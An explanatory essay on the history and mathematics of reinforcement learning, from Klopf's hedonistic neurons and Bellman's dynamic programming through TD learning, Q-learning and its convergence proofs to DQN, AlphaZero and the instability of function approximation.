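In 1972 the physiologist Harry Klopf, a senior scientist with the US Air Force, proposed that individual neurons are hedonists. Each neuron would adjust its connections to get more of a local equivalent of pleasure and less of a local equivalent of pain, so the law of effect would apply to single cells as well as to whole animals. Klopf thought intelligence was about maximising something, whereas most researchers at the time treated neurons as logic gates, and theories of living systems emphasised homeostasis, the tendency to keep conditions constant.

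Klopf persuaded the Air Force to fund a project at the University of Massachusetts to find out whether the idea was new and worth pursuing. Barto joined as a postdoctoral researcher in the late 1970s. Richard Sutton had found Klopf's work in the Stanford library and written to him, and Klopf suggested that he apply to Massachusetts. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview with Communications of the ACM, Barto recalls that the senior investigators left them alone for five years.

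They concluded that AI researchers had mostly neglected trial and error, often while believing that they were studying it. Barto blames a confusion with error correction, in which a teacher supplies the right answer and the machine moves its own answer closer to it. In trial and error, the machine finds out only how well it did, and has to try something else to see whether it could have done better. By 1955, Farley and Clark had moved from trial and error to classifying patterns. In 1960, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff used the phrase "trial and error" for a method that corrected errors against known answers. Samuel also moved toward error correction when he used book games, but he did so knowingly.

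Klopf's hypothesis led the group back to Michie's pole. Barto, Sutton and Anderson balanced it with two artificial neurons in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (1983). One, now known as the actor, chose the pushes. It had a weight for each box that made a push to the right more or less likely, and random noise made it try both directions. The other, the critic, learned to predict how bad things would be from each box. The system received a penalty of −1 when it failed and nothing otherwise.

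The critic's predictions let the actor learn between failures. Suppose the critic predicts −0.8 for a box in which the pole is leaning badly and −0.2 for one in which it is nearly upright. If a push moves the system from the first box to the second, the prediction rises by about 0.6, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat that push in the first box. A push that moves the system from the second box to the first counts as a punishment, even if the pole later recovers. The critic corrects its predictions from the same changes, as Samuel's program did with its scores. Five years later, in the paper that set out this method of prediction in general, Sutton called Samuel's program the method's earliest and best-known use.

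BOXES learned only when the pole fell, so the better it balanced, the less often it learned. To see how much this mattered, Barto and his colleagues simulated BOXES and their own actor-critic system on the same cart, with the state divided into 162 boxes. They ran each system ten times with different random numbers, stopping a run after 100 failures or 500,000 steps (about 2.8 hours of balancing). Almost all the actor-critic runs reached 500,000 steps before their hundredth failure, but only one BOXES run did. Although they tested only one task and had written both programs themselves, the gap was large.

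The critic came from psychology. Barto told Communications of the ACM that its method was based on theories of animal learning in which a signal that predicts a reward comes to act as a reward itself. He said the group didn't fully appreciate the connection with Samuel's work at first, and the connection with dynamic programming surprised him even more.

### Samuel and Bellman

Barto was also surprised that Samuel and Bellman apparently didn't know of each other's work, even though both made their main contributions in the 1950s. He writes that he and his colleagues found no publication by either man that mentions the other. He thinks the most likely reason is that early AI had too little contact with control engineering and operations research. He adds that checkers was very different from the problems that interested Bellman, and that nobody thought dynamic programming had anything to do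 with learning.

Barto is wrong about Bellman. In 1965 Bellman published a paper on how dynamic programming could find the best moves in chess and checkers. On the first page he calls Samuel's program the most successful of the programs for these games, and his first reference is to a reprint of Samuel's 1959 paper. His interest in checkers went beyond this paper, which also lists four reports he wrote in 1964 for Hughes Research Laboratories, including one on chess endgames and one on checkers.

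The equation in Bellman's paper is very close to Samuel's method of backing up scores. Let $f(p)$ be 1 if White can force a win in chess from position $p$, −1 if White must lose, and 0 if the game is a draw. If $T_W$ is a move by White and $T_B$ a reply by Black, then

$$f(p) = \max_{T_W}\,\min_{T_B}\, f(T_B T_W\, p)$$

White chooses the move whose value is highest after Black's best reply. Samuel's program did the same calculation, but it used estimated scores and looked only a few moves ahead.

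But Bellman wanted to solve the games exactly. He admitted that his equation was computationally useless for the whole of chess, which has too many positions, so he turned to endings with only kings and pawns. Pawn moves and captures can't be undone, so he grouped the positions that could reach one another by king moves alone. With two kings on 64 squares, a group contains at most $64^2 = 4{,}096$ positions. A computer could solve the groups nearest the end of the game first, then use those answers to solve the groups that lead to them. Bellman proposed to do the same for checkers, starting from the number of men left on the board, and predicted that "within ten years, checkers will be a completely decidable game".

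Schaeffer and Lake credit this prediction to a "Richard Bellin" and quote it as an example of the exaggerated claims that followed Samuel's win over Nealey. In his paper, Bellman bases it instead on his own method and the prospect of bigger computers. He was too optimistic about the date. By 1996 Schaeffer's group had worked backwards through all 443,748,401,247 positions with eight or fewer pieces, but they didn't prove that perfect play leads to a draw until 2007.

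So Bellman knew about Samuel's program and took checkers seriously. But the only sign in Bellman's article that the program learns is the title of Samuel's paper in the references. Since Bellman did cite Samuel, Barto's explanation works better as a reason why Bellman missed the connection than as a reason why he didn't cite him. Barto may be right about Samuel, whose 1959 paper has 19 notes, one citing Farley and Clark and none citing Bellman. But Samuel had some contact with operations research, and by 1967 he was citing its literature to show that his way of skipping useless branches of a search was a special case of a known technique.

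### Why dynamic programming looked useless for learning

The usual form of dynamic programming starts at the last decision and works back to the first, as Massé did with his reservoirs. A learner has to make its decisions in the opposite order, so it makes the first one without having solved the later ones. Dynamic programming also needs the probability of every outcome in advance, whereas trial and error is meant to work without them.

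Barto explains how to resolve the difficulty about direction. Suppose a learner always passes through states A, B and C in that order and then receives a reward of 1, with no discount. We can work backwards and find in a single pass that C, B and A are each worth 1. Now suppose the learner starts with a value of zero for each state and only moves forward, replacing the value of each state it leaves with the value of the next one, or with the reward at the end. After the first trip, only C has the right value. After the second trip B has it too, and after the third A does. Three forward trips produce the same values as one backward pass, and the learner never needs to know in advance where its moves will lead.

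Few AI researchers saw this. According to Barto, they largely dismissed dynamic programming as a recursive way of writing breadth-first search, which examines every possibility one step ahead, then every possibility two steps ahead, and so on. Nils Nilsson's 1971 book on problem-solving presented it that way. This description leaves out that dynamic programming saves and reuses its answers. Samuel's rote learner had been doing that since the 1950s, and by 1959 its tape held about 53,000 checkers positions.

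## When was machine learning from reward recognised as dynamic programming?

Several people noticed before 1989 that machines learning from reward could be solving Bellman's equation, but few others pursued the idea. The connection became widely known after Christopher Watkins explained it in his doctoral thesis that year and used it to design a new learning method.

### Early sightings

In 1961 Minsky mentioned dynamic programming in a footnote to his discussion of Samuel's checkers program. He thought one might use it where a formula could replace the step-by-step backing-up of scores, but this did not help with a game as large as checkers.

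In 1974 Ian Witten submitted a paper, published in 1977, on a controller that learns to act well in a Markov decision process without knowing the probabilities. Sutton and Barto think it is the earliest publication of a temporal-difference (TD) learning rule, which moves each prediction towards the reward received plus the next prediction. Samuel had used the same principle for his scores, but Witten's rule has the modern form, and he wrote it for Markov decision processes, which Bellman had named.

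Paul Werbos started from the Bellman equation. He says in *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence* that in 1967 he proposed building systems that learn to approximate its solution, and that he published the idea in 1968. He described a fuller design in a thesis proposal to Harvard, which *New Designs for Universal Stability in Classical Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* dates to 23 September 1972. In this design, one network learned to predict the environment, another chose the actions, and a third, the critic, learned the value function. Werbos called his way of training the critic "heuristic dynamic programming" and considers it essentially the same as TD learning. He soon found that it learned too slowly on systems of even moderate complexity, and developed other methods to replace it.

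These are Werbos's own recollections, but there is independent support for his priority. Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in their 1989 conference paper *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, cite his 1977 paper and name him as the first person they knew of to suggest such algorithms in the context of dynamic programming.

*Advanced Forecasting Methods for Global Crisis Warning and Models of Intelligence* (Werbos, 1977) was easy to miss. It appeared in a yearbook called *General Systems* and begins with the forecasting needs of the Maryland Crisis Warning and Management project. It also had few potential readers, because hardly anyone in the 1970s was working on machines that learned by trial and error.

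Obscurity can't be the whole explanation. Sutton and Barto found Witten's paper in 1981, as they were finishing their pole-balancing system, but by their own account the full integration of dynamic programming with learning came only later, with Watkins.

### Sutton's method of prediction

In 1988 Sutton studied the idea behind the pole-balancer's critic on its own, as a general method of prediction with no actions to choose. Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday raises the figure to 75%. Usually, the forecaster would learn by waiting until Saturday and comparing both forecasts with the weather. With Sutton's method, the forecaster decides on Tuesday that Monday's figure was probably too low, and gives a higher one the next time conditions look like Monday's.

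If state $s$ leads to reward $r$ and then to state $s'$, the simplest form of the rule for predicting a discounted return is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\bigr]$$

Here $V$ is the current estimate of the value function, and $r + \gamma V(s')$ is the target. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target.

To see how this relates to Bellman, take an owner in the machine-repair problem who never repairs, and whose current estimates are 10 for Good and 4 for Worn. Putting these estimates into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for a Good machine gives $10 + 0.9\,[\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 4] = 16.3$. An owner who doesn't know how often the machine wears out can't calculate this, but can run the machine for a day and see its condition. If it is still Good, the target is $10 + 0.9 \times 10 =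 19$. If it is Worn, the target is $10 + 0.9 \times 4 = 13.6$. The two are equally likely, so the average target is also 16.3. Each target is therefore a one-sample estimate of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and updating the value estimate in small steps averages these samples.

Barto and colleagues derived the rule by taking the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation and replacing the two unknown averages, of the reward and of the next state's value, with the observed reward and the value of the observed next state. The formula does not include the probabilities because the environment produces outcomes with the right frequencies.

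The target depends partly on another estimate, which may be wrong. It still helps on average because an error in the next state's value is multiplied by $\gamma$, which is also why value iteration converges. If a learner collects $n$ rewards before using an estimate, the error is multiplied by $\gamma^n$ instead. With a discount of 0.9 and three rewards, the largest average error over all states is at most 73% of what it was. Barto and colleagues write that the average of such a target is "always better" than the current estimate, but strictly this is true only of that largest error. If the estimate for Good is already right and the estimate for Worn is wrong, an update can make the estimate for Good worse for a while.

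Waiting for the real outcome avoids this problem, but Sutton showed that it often gives worse predictions. Suppose a player has reached a certain bad position in nine games and lost them all. In the tenth game, a position the player has never seen leads to the bad one, and then the player gets lucky and wins. A method that learns only from outcomes would rate the new position a certain win. If TD learning goes through the ten games repeatedly with small steps, it settles on a 1 in 10 chance of winning from the bad position, and the same chance from the new one because it has only led to the bad one.

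Estimating the transition probabilities from those ten games and then solving the Bellman equation would give the same answers. Sutton proved that this holds whenever each state has its own entry in a table. His 1988 paper therefore contained the link with dynamic programming, but Barto and colleagues say that he discussed it only briefly.

### The random walk

Sutton tested the method on a random walk. A counter starts on the middle square of five and moves left or right with equal probability until it falls off one end. The learner predicts, from each square, the chance that the counter will fall off the right end. The correct answers, from left to right, are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.

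He compared a family of rules called TD(λ), which differ in how strongly they apply each correction to earlier predictions. If λ is 0, only the latest prediction changes. If λ is 1, every earlier prediction in the walk gets the full correction, and the total is the same as if the learner had waited for the outcome. To see why, let $P_t$ be the prediction at step $t$ and $z$ the outcome, 1 for the right-hand end and 0 for the left. The error in a prediction is the sum of all the later changes:

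$$z - P_t = (P_{t+1} - P_t) + (P_{t+2} - P_{t+1}) + \cdots + (z - P_m)$$

where $P_m$ is the last prediction before the walk ends.

Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learner went through the same ten walks repeatedly until its predictions settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest errors and λ = 1, which waits for the outcome, gave the largest. When it saw each walk only once, λ = 1 was still the worst, but a λ of about 0.3 was best because λ = 0 carries information back from the ends too slowly. The walk is a favourable test for TD learning because the chance of ending on the right depends only on the current square. If the squares left out something important about the past, as a poorly chosen state can, relying on the next prediction would be riskier.

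### A book in the company library

In *Reinforcement Learning: some history*, Watkins describes himself as a "thoroughly unsuccessful" graduate student at Cambridge, where from 1982 to 1985 he tried to formalise the psychologist Jean Piaget's theories of how intelligence develops in children. He then joined the AI group at Philips, which sent him to a machine-learning workshop in Irvine, California, in 1987. During a talk that bored him, he asked whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning. The speaker replied that it had "all been done". Sutton liked the question, introduced himself afterwards, and gave Watkins some of his papers, including the 1983 one on pole-balancing.

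Watkins read that paper again and again on the flight home. The algorithm was simple but seemed unconnected to any existing theory. Watkins thought there must be a theory to explain why it worked, and looked for one in the Philips library, which was small and rather out of date. There he found *Applied Dynamic Programming*, which Bellman and Dreyfus had published in 1962.

The book explained how to calculate the best policy for an MDP whose probabilities are all known. Watkins asked whether a small animal, or some other agent, living in an MDP could learn the best policy without knowing the MDP's structure, and how much it would have to remember. The agent would see one state at a time, choose an action, receive a reward and move to the next state.

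Value iteration can update every state in each sweep and account for every possible outcome. An agent inside the decision process can learn only from the state it is in, the action it takes and the one outcome that follows. Its choices also affect which states it sees next. Watkins called learning under these conditions incremental dynamic programming. The 1983 actor-critic system fitted this description, as did a family of other possible algorithms, many of them using Sutton's TD method to estimate future returns. Watkins eventually settled on the simplest, one-step Q-learning.

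### The Q-learning rule

Even if the agent learned $v_*$, the value of each state under the best policy, it would have to know where each action leads to use it. Learning $v_*$ from single experiences is also awkward, because the Bellman equation for the best policy averages over the outcomes of each action before taking the maximum over actions. The agent would need the average result of every action in a state, but each experience provides only one result of one action.

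Watkins avoided both difficulties by giving each action in each state a value of its own. Let $Q_*(s,a)$ be the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Then $v_*(s)$ is the largest of the values $Q_*(s,a)$, and the Bellman equation becomes

$$Q_*(s,a) = \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_*(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

The maximum is now inside the average, so one experience is enough for a sample of the right-hand side. Replacing the average with that sample, as in TD learning, gives the Q-learning rule:

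$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Suppose the owner's table has 0 for repairing a Worn machine, and the best value for a Good machine is 10. The owner pays 2 for a repair and finds the machine Good. The target is $-2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 7$. With a step size of 0.5, the entry moves halfway from 0 to 7, to 3.5. If nothing else changes, a second repair raises it to 5.25.

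Value iteration also gave 7 for a repair in its second sweep, but only by using a model of what a repair does. With enough experience and suitable step sizes, the table should settle at 62.76 for running a Good machine, 53.03 for running a Worn one and 54.48 for repairing it. The owner can then see that repairing a Worn machine is better than running it, without estimating how often machines wear out.

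Q-learning's target uses the best next action even if the agent takes a different one, so the agent can try actions at random and still learn the values of the best policy. The critic in the 1983 system instead learns the values of states under the current policy, including the policy's mistakes. That system also stores its policy separately from its values. In his 1990 paper *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton points out that Q-learning needs only one table, which he calls a cross between an evaluation function and a policy.

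The rule doesn't tell the agent which actions to try. Suppose all the entries start at zero and the owner always takes the action with the highest value, running the machine if there is a tie. The first time the machine is Worn, running it earns 4, so that entry rises above zero. The owner therefore never tries repair, and its entry stays at zero. The value of running a Worn machine climbs to 40, and the owner never discovers that a repair would be worth 54.48.

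Watkins says that reinforcement learning is in this sense only half an algorithm, and that the other half is the control of exploration. His example is an agent on a 500-by-500 grid that moves at random a tenth of the time. Partway through learning, it has fallen into habitual paths that are not the best. If its initial estimates are too high instead of too low, it explores far too much, which does no harm on the grid but would in a larger problem.

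### Proving that it works

Watkins had sketched a proof that the table converges to the right values. In the spring of 1989 Barto was on sabbatical at Watkins's old college in Cambridge, and Watkins showed him a draft. Barto and Sutton commented on it. Barto became the external examiner, and Watkins submitted the thesis in May.

The three then wrote two papers explaining actor-critic methods in terms of MDPs. One was the December conference paper on neural networks. The other, *Learning and Sequential Decision Making* (Barto, Sutton and Watkins, 1990), had appeared as a technical report in September 1989 and includes tutorials on dynamic programming for non-engineers interested in animal learning.

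Peter Dayan, a graduate student at Edinburgh, noticed that the proof sketch did not show convergence with probability 1, the guarantee that an individual learner will end up with the right values, apart from cases of zero probability. He and Watkins published a corrected proof in 1992. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, had already credited the thesis with proving convergence with probability 1.

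The proof applies to a table with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount below 1. The agent has to keep trying every action in every state forever. Sutton and colleagues call this a weak condition because any algorithm that solves the problem would have to meet it, although no real learner can literally do so. The step sizes $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \ldots$ used for each entry must also satisfy

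$$\sum_n \alpha_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n \alpha_n^2 < \infty$$

The first condition keeps the steps large enough to correct a bad initial guess, and the second ensures that random variation eventually dies out. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both, but a constant step of 0.5 violates the second. Even if every entry in the repair problem were exactly right, the next day with a Good machine would give a target of about 66.5 or 59.0, and the value of 62.76 would move up or down by nearly 2.

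In 1994 Tommi Jaakkola, Michael Jordan and Satinder Singh published a more general proof, and so did John Tsitsiklis. Both proofs treated Q-learning as a case of stochastic approximation, a statistical method dating from 1951 for solving equations with noisy measurements. Applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any two tables brings them closer together, as in value iteration. A learner sees only noisy samples of that right-hand side, but the noise averages out under the conditions on the step sizes. Jaakkola and his colleagues also covered TD(λ), while Tsitsiklis allowed for updates that use out-of-date entries and for some problems without a discount.

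These theorems guarantee that the agent will eventually reach the right answer, but not that it will do so in a reasonable time. They also assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action. In 1991 Sutton and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how far the guarantees extended to other ways of representing the values.

### Who gets the credit

Engineers already had ways to control Markov processes with unknown probabilities. Most of these methods estimated the probabilities from experience, then used the estimates as a model to work out a policy. Sutton and colleagues argued that Q-learning needs far less computation at each step because it doesn't use a model. They also mentioned a method that the control researchers A. Jalali and M. Ferguson published in 1989. Like Q-learning, it updates only the state the system is in, but it needs a model. The two lines of work had developed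 independently.

In 1996 Dimitri Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis published a book on combining dynamic programming with neural networks, an approach they named neuro-dynamic programming. In a later overview, *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas treats the term as another name for reinforcement learning.

People still disagree about when this was recognised. *A Retrospective on Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Control* (2009) dates it to "some three decades" earlier, around the time of Werbos's 1977 paper. Werbos says he was the first to discuss the link and that it became well known mainly through his later papers. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that he had been arguing for it since 1977, but they describe Watkins's use of MDPs as widely adopted. Both accounts may be right about their own fields, since Werbos wrote largely for control engineers and Sutton and Barto for machine-learning researchers.

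The theory soon led to other new methods in machine learning. In 1990 Sutton introduced Dyna, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and applies the same learning rule to real and imagined experience. In a small maze, an actor-critic version without imagined steps learned only one more step of the route on each early trip. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, it usually found the shortest route by the fourth trip.

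Sutton also compared actor-critic and Q-learning versions of Dyna in a maze where he blocked the usual route after 1,000 steps. The actor-critic version earned almost no reward in the next 2,000 steps, while the Q-learning versions found another route after about 800. These problems were small enough to store every value in a table, but in this maze Q-learning, which came from the theory, adapted better than the older actor-critic method.

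In the line of work that became modern reinforcement learning, Barto, Sutton and Anderson had an algorithm that could balance a pole by 1983. Researchers later used dynamic programming, a theory from the 1950s, to explain why it worked, and Watkins then used the theory to design Q-learning. Werbos had used Bellman's equation to design a learning machine about a decade before the pole-balancing work, but few people noticed, and he found his first method too slow.

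## What did reinforcement learning take from dynamic programming?

Reinforcement learning took a vocabulary, several algorithms and a set of proofs from dynamic programming. Almost everyone in the field now uses the vocabulary. The algorithms are still used in altered forms, some of which no longer train their value estimates by bootstrapping. The proofs have carried over least well, because the strongest ones assume a table with an entry for every state, and most of the programs that made the field famous use neural networks instead.

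### States, policies and values

Samuel wrote about scoring polynomials, Michie about boxes and Klopf about pleasure-seeking neurons. A researcher today can describe all their systems in terms of states, policies and value functions, and can apply results from one system to another. For example, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) notes that anyone who has described a problem as an MDP knows that it has a deterministic optimal policy and that dynamic programming can find it.

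The vocabulary helps even when nobody can write down the probabilities. In the 1990s Robert Crites, a student of Barto's, trained controllers for four elevators in a ten-storey building, a system with over $10^{22}$ states by his estimate. Barto tried to list the transition probabilities and found it impossible, because they depended on passengers arriving, buttons being pressed and cars moving, all at the same time. Crites didn't need the list because he had a simulator that could produce one next state at a time. After 60,000 simulated hours of training, which took four days on a workstation, his controllers beat the best rules the group knew of. The comparison was also in simulation, and no elevator company tried the controllers.

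Abel and colleagues argue that the vocabulary has also narrowed the field. Reinforcement learning has a standard model of the environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent, only particular algorithms such as Q-learning. Since every MDP has an optimal policy, researchers tend to treat learning as a search that stops when the agent finds one, and to neglect agents that have to keep adapting. The field also usually assumes the "reward hypothesis", that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number.

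In 2023 Michael Bowling and others worked out when this last assumption is true. A suitable reward exists only if the preferences behind the goal satisfy five axioms. One of them, completeness, requires every pair of outcomes to be ranked, with ties allowed. Someone who thinks that justice and happiness can't be compared doesn't satisfy this axiom. Abel and his colleagues would drop the first two habits and keep reward as one of several ways to express goals.

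Their complaint about agents is relevant to the comparison with agent foundations. Dynamic programming gave learning researchers an exact account of the problem and its ideal solution, but very little about the machine that has to find that solution. The field produced many working programs without settling what an agent is. Abel and his colleagues want a theory of agents and name Hutter's work on AIXI as one of their inspirations, but their position paper doesn't test whether such a theory would lead to better programs. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) looks for a theory of agents in biology. It proposes modeling adaptation partly as an open-ended search for novelty, and basing the idea of an agent on theories of how life began.

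*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) derives Bellman's equation from three conditions. First, some summary of the past must contain everything that affects what happens next. Second, the return must build up step by step, as a sum does. Third, the agent's way of weighing uncertain outcomes must work in stages, so that averaging over tomorrow's outcomes and then over today's gives the same answer as averaging over both together. With ordinary probabilities, the whole history can always serve as the summary, so only the other two conditions can fail.

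Suppose someone needs a total of 10 by tonight and has one decision left. They can take 4 for certain or gamble on an even chance of 10 or nothing. A person who already has 6 should take the 4, and a person who has nothing should gamble. If the state doesn't record past winnings, the two people are in the same state but need different actions, so no Bellman equation on those states can give both of them the right action. We can fix this by adding the running total to the state and paying a reward of 1 at the end for reaching 10. Rosas and colleagues show that many extensions of the theory work by enlarging the state or changing the return.

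### From value iteration to Atari games

Watkins turned value iteration into Q-learning by replacing the average over next states with a single observed next state. In 2013 researchers at DeepMind, an AI company in London, replaced Q-learning's table of values with a neural network. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play Atari video games from the screen images and the score. There are far too many possible images for a table, so the network takes the recent images as input and estimates a value for each joystick action. A version published in 2015 played 49 games with the same design.

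Lecturers at the University of Pennsylvania break the method into steps. The program takes an action and stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay memory. It then draws a random batch of stored experiences and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\Bigl[\,Q_\theta(s,a) - \bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a')\bigr)\Bigr]^2$$

This is the squared difference between the network's estimate and the Q-learning target. The weights $\bar\theta$ belong to the target network, an older copy of the network that the program only occasionally replaces with the current one.

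Both devices make learning steadier. Successive screens in a game look nearly the same, so a network trained on them in order would keep adjusting to whatever had just happened. Random draws from the replay memory mix old and new situations and let the program use each experience many times. Without the target network, every change to the weights would also change the targets. The target network is an older copy that keeps the targets fixed for a while, and each replacement of the copy works roughly like a new sweep of value iteration.

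### From policy iteration to AlphaZero

Howard's policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it by looking ahead. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) alternates between the same two steps. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, which is a policy, and a prediction of the result. Before each move, the program searches hundreds of continuations, concentrating on moves that have high probabilities and lead to positions with good predicted results. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so it serves as the improvement step.

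After each game, training brings the network's move probabilities closer to how often the search explored each move, and its predicted result closer to the final one. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

The target for the prediction is therefore a real outcome, without bootstrapping. If White wins, every position in which White was to move gets a target of 1, even one where White was losing until Black blundered. Michie's matchboxes assigned credit in the same crude way. The target for the moves depends on estimates, because the search scores unfinished lines with the network's predictions, much as Samuel's program did with its formula.

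Seohong Park points out in *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025) that AlphaZero, its predecessor AlphaGo and its successor MuZero did not use TD learning on board games. MuZero did, however, use bootstrapped targets when it played Atari.

Howard's proof that no round of policy iteration makes the policy worse doesn't apply to AlphaZero, because AlphaZero estimates the values, and it improves its play only in the positions it reaches.

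### Why the proofs stop at the table

When the values are stored in a table, value iteration always converges, and Q-learning converges with probability 1 under the conditions on exploration and step sizes. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula or network that has fewer adjustable numbers than there are states. Correcting the estimate for one state then changes the estimates for others, which can be disastrous.

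Sutton and Barto use a two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. State A always leads to B. Suppose that B leads back to itself nine times in ten and otherwise the process ends. Every reward is 0, so the true values are 0. The learner has one adjustable number, $w$, and estimates the value of A as $w$ and of B as $2w$, so its estimates are exactly right when $w$ is 0. Let $w$ start at 10, with a discount of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1.

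When the learner moves from A to B, the target for A is $0.99 \times 20 = 19.8$. The estimate is 10, so the learner raises $w$ by a tenth of the difference, to 10.98. This also raises the estimate for B, to 21.96. On the next move from A to B, the gap between estimate and target has grown from 9.8 to 10.76, and $w$ rises to 12.06. Each of these updates multiplies $w$ by 1.098. After a hundred of them, $w$ is above 100,000, and a smaller step size would only slow the growth.

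A learner that also learns from what happens in B is safe, because a high estimate for B can't last when the learner keeps observing that B gives no reward. When the process ends in B, the target is 0 and the estimate is $2w$, so the correction cuts $w$ by 40%. If the learner spends ten steps in B before the end, one complete run takes $w$ from 10 to about 6.4.

The danger arises in off-policy learning, where the learner evaluates one policy using data from another. Suppose the policy that produced the data takes an action in B that the policy under evaluation would never take. The learner discards those experiences because they provide no information about the policy it is evaluating. Only the updates from A to B remain, and $w$ grows without limit.

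Dynamic programming can fail in the same way even when all the probabilities are known. Starting again from $w = 10$, one exact sweep gives 19.8 for A and $0.99 \times 0.9 \times 20 = 17.82$ for B. The largest error falls from 20 to 19.8, as the theory guarantees. But no single $w$ produces both numbers. The closest fit by least squares is about 11.09, which makes the estimate for B 22.18. The fit has pushed the largest error above its starting value of 20, so repeating the sweep and the fit makes the estimates grow without limit. This fit weights A and B equally, but the policy would spend ten steps in B for each one in A. Giving B ten times the weight yields a $w$ of about 9.18, so the estimates shrink.

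Sutton and Barto call function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training the "deadly triad". Learning can be kept stable with any two, but may diverge with all three. Exact sweeps count as off-policy because they treat all states alike, however rarely the policy visits them. Leemon Baird published a more striking example in 1995. It has seven states and eight adjustable weights, more than enough to represent the true values, and again every reward is 0. The weights still diverge for any step size, even if the learner makes exact updates to all the states at once. They converge if the learner updates each state as often as the policy visits it.

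Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that this holds generally for linear estimates, which are weighted sums of features of the state. If the learner follows the policy it is evaluating, and suitable step sizes shrink over time, TD(λ) converges with probability 1. The error it ends with is at most

$$\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

times the smallest error possible with those features, if each state counts in proportion to how often the policy visits it. With a discount of 0.9, that is a factor of 10 when λ is 0 and a factor of 1 when λ is 1 and there is no bootstrapping. The theorem covers prediction for a fixed policy and doesn't extend to neural networks. The same paper includes a nonlinear formula with which TD learning diverges even on the policy's own data.

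Sutton and Barto show that a learner can't avoid these problems by adjusting the weights until the two sides of the Bellman equation match as closely as possible, because it can't tell from data alone how closely they match. Suppose a learner sees what looks like one state, with a reward of 1 half the time and −1 half the time. If it is a single state with a random reward, an estimate of 0 can satisfy the equation. If it is two states that look alike, one always giving 1 and the other −1, then 0 is wrong for both. The two cases can produce exactly the same data. Gradient-TD methods use a related objective that a learner can estimate from data, and they remain stable off-policy at roughly twice the computation.

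DQN combines all three dangerous ingredients: a neural network, bootstrapped targets, and a replay memory full of experiences from older policies. The target network doesn't remove the danger in principle. In the two-state example, with updates only from A to B, an older copy of the network would hold the target at 19.8 until $w$ reached it, then the next copy would raise the target to 39.2, and so on. DQN learned many games anyway. Sutton and Barto knew of no case of Q-learning diverging when the agent mostly took the actions it rated highest, but also of no proof that it couldn't.

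### TD-Gammon

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM used TD learning and self-play to train a neural network to play backgammon. The program, TD-Gammon, started with little knowledge of the game and came close to the level of the world's best players. Barto was surprised that it played so well and that it learned so fast compared with dynamic programming.

Barto estimated that one exact sweep of backgammon's roughly $10^{20}$ states would have taken the fastest computers of the day over 1,000 years, which works out to about three billion states a second. TD-Gammon needed somewhat more than a million games. Even at 100 positions a game, a million games would cover at most one state in a trillion.

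It could ignore the rest because most backgammon positions almost never come up in play. In self-play, it learned about positions in proportion to how often they occurred. Barto illustrates the saving in computation with a simpler task, predicting the average result of a fixed strategy from the opening position. The computation needed to solve the equations exactly grows quickly with the number of states. Playing sample games and averaging the results avoids that growth, though a very accurate answer still takes a lot of computation.

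No theorem guaranteed that TD-Gammon would work. It used bootstrapping and a neural network, but it avoided off-policy training because it learned about its own play from its own games. The 1997 theorem offers a possible reason this helped, but it came several years later and doesn't cover TD-Gammon's nonlinear network or changing policy. Rawat says that theory in reinforcement learning often arrives years after someone has shown that an algorithm works.

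### Does Q-learning work on long tasks?

A robot may have to take a thousand actions before it learns whether it has succeeded. Park believes that current forms of Q-learning can't scale to tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions, however much data and computing power they get. He thinks this is because errors in the bootstrapped targets pass from each estimate to the one before it.

Small errors can add up over a long task. In an undiscounted task of 1,000 steps with a single reward of 1 at the end, the estimate at the start will be too high by 1, as much as the whole reward, if each estimate is 0.001 above its target. Errors in Q-learning do tend to be upward, because the target uses the maximum of the estimated action values, which is often an overestimate.

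In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues tested how well learning from stored data scales. They built datasets about 1,000 times the usual size for simulated robots that moved cubes, solved puzzles or walked through mazes. They gave the learners exact states and made sure the data were sufficient to solve every task. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and performance often levelled off far below the best possible. Larger networks and longer training didn't fix this.

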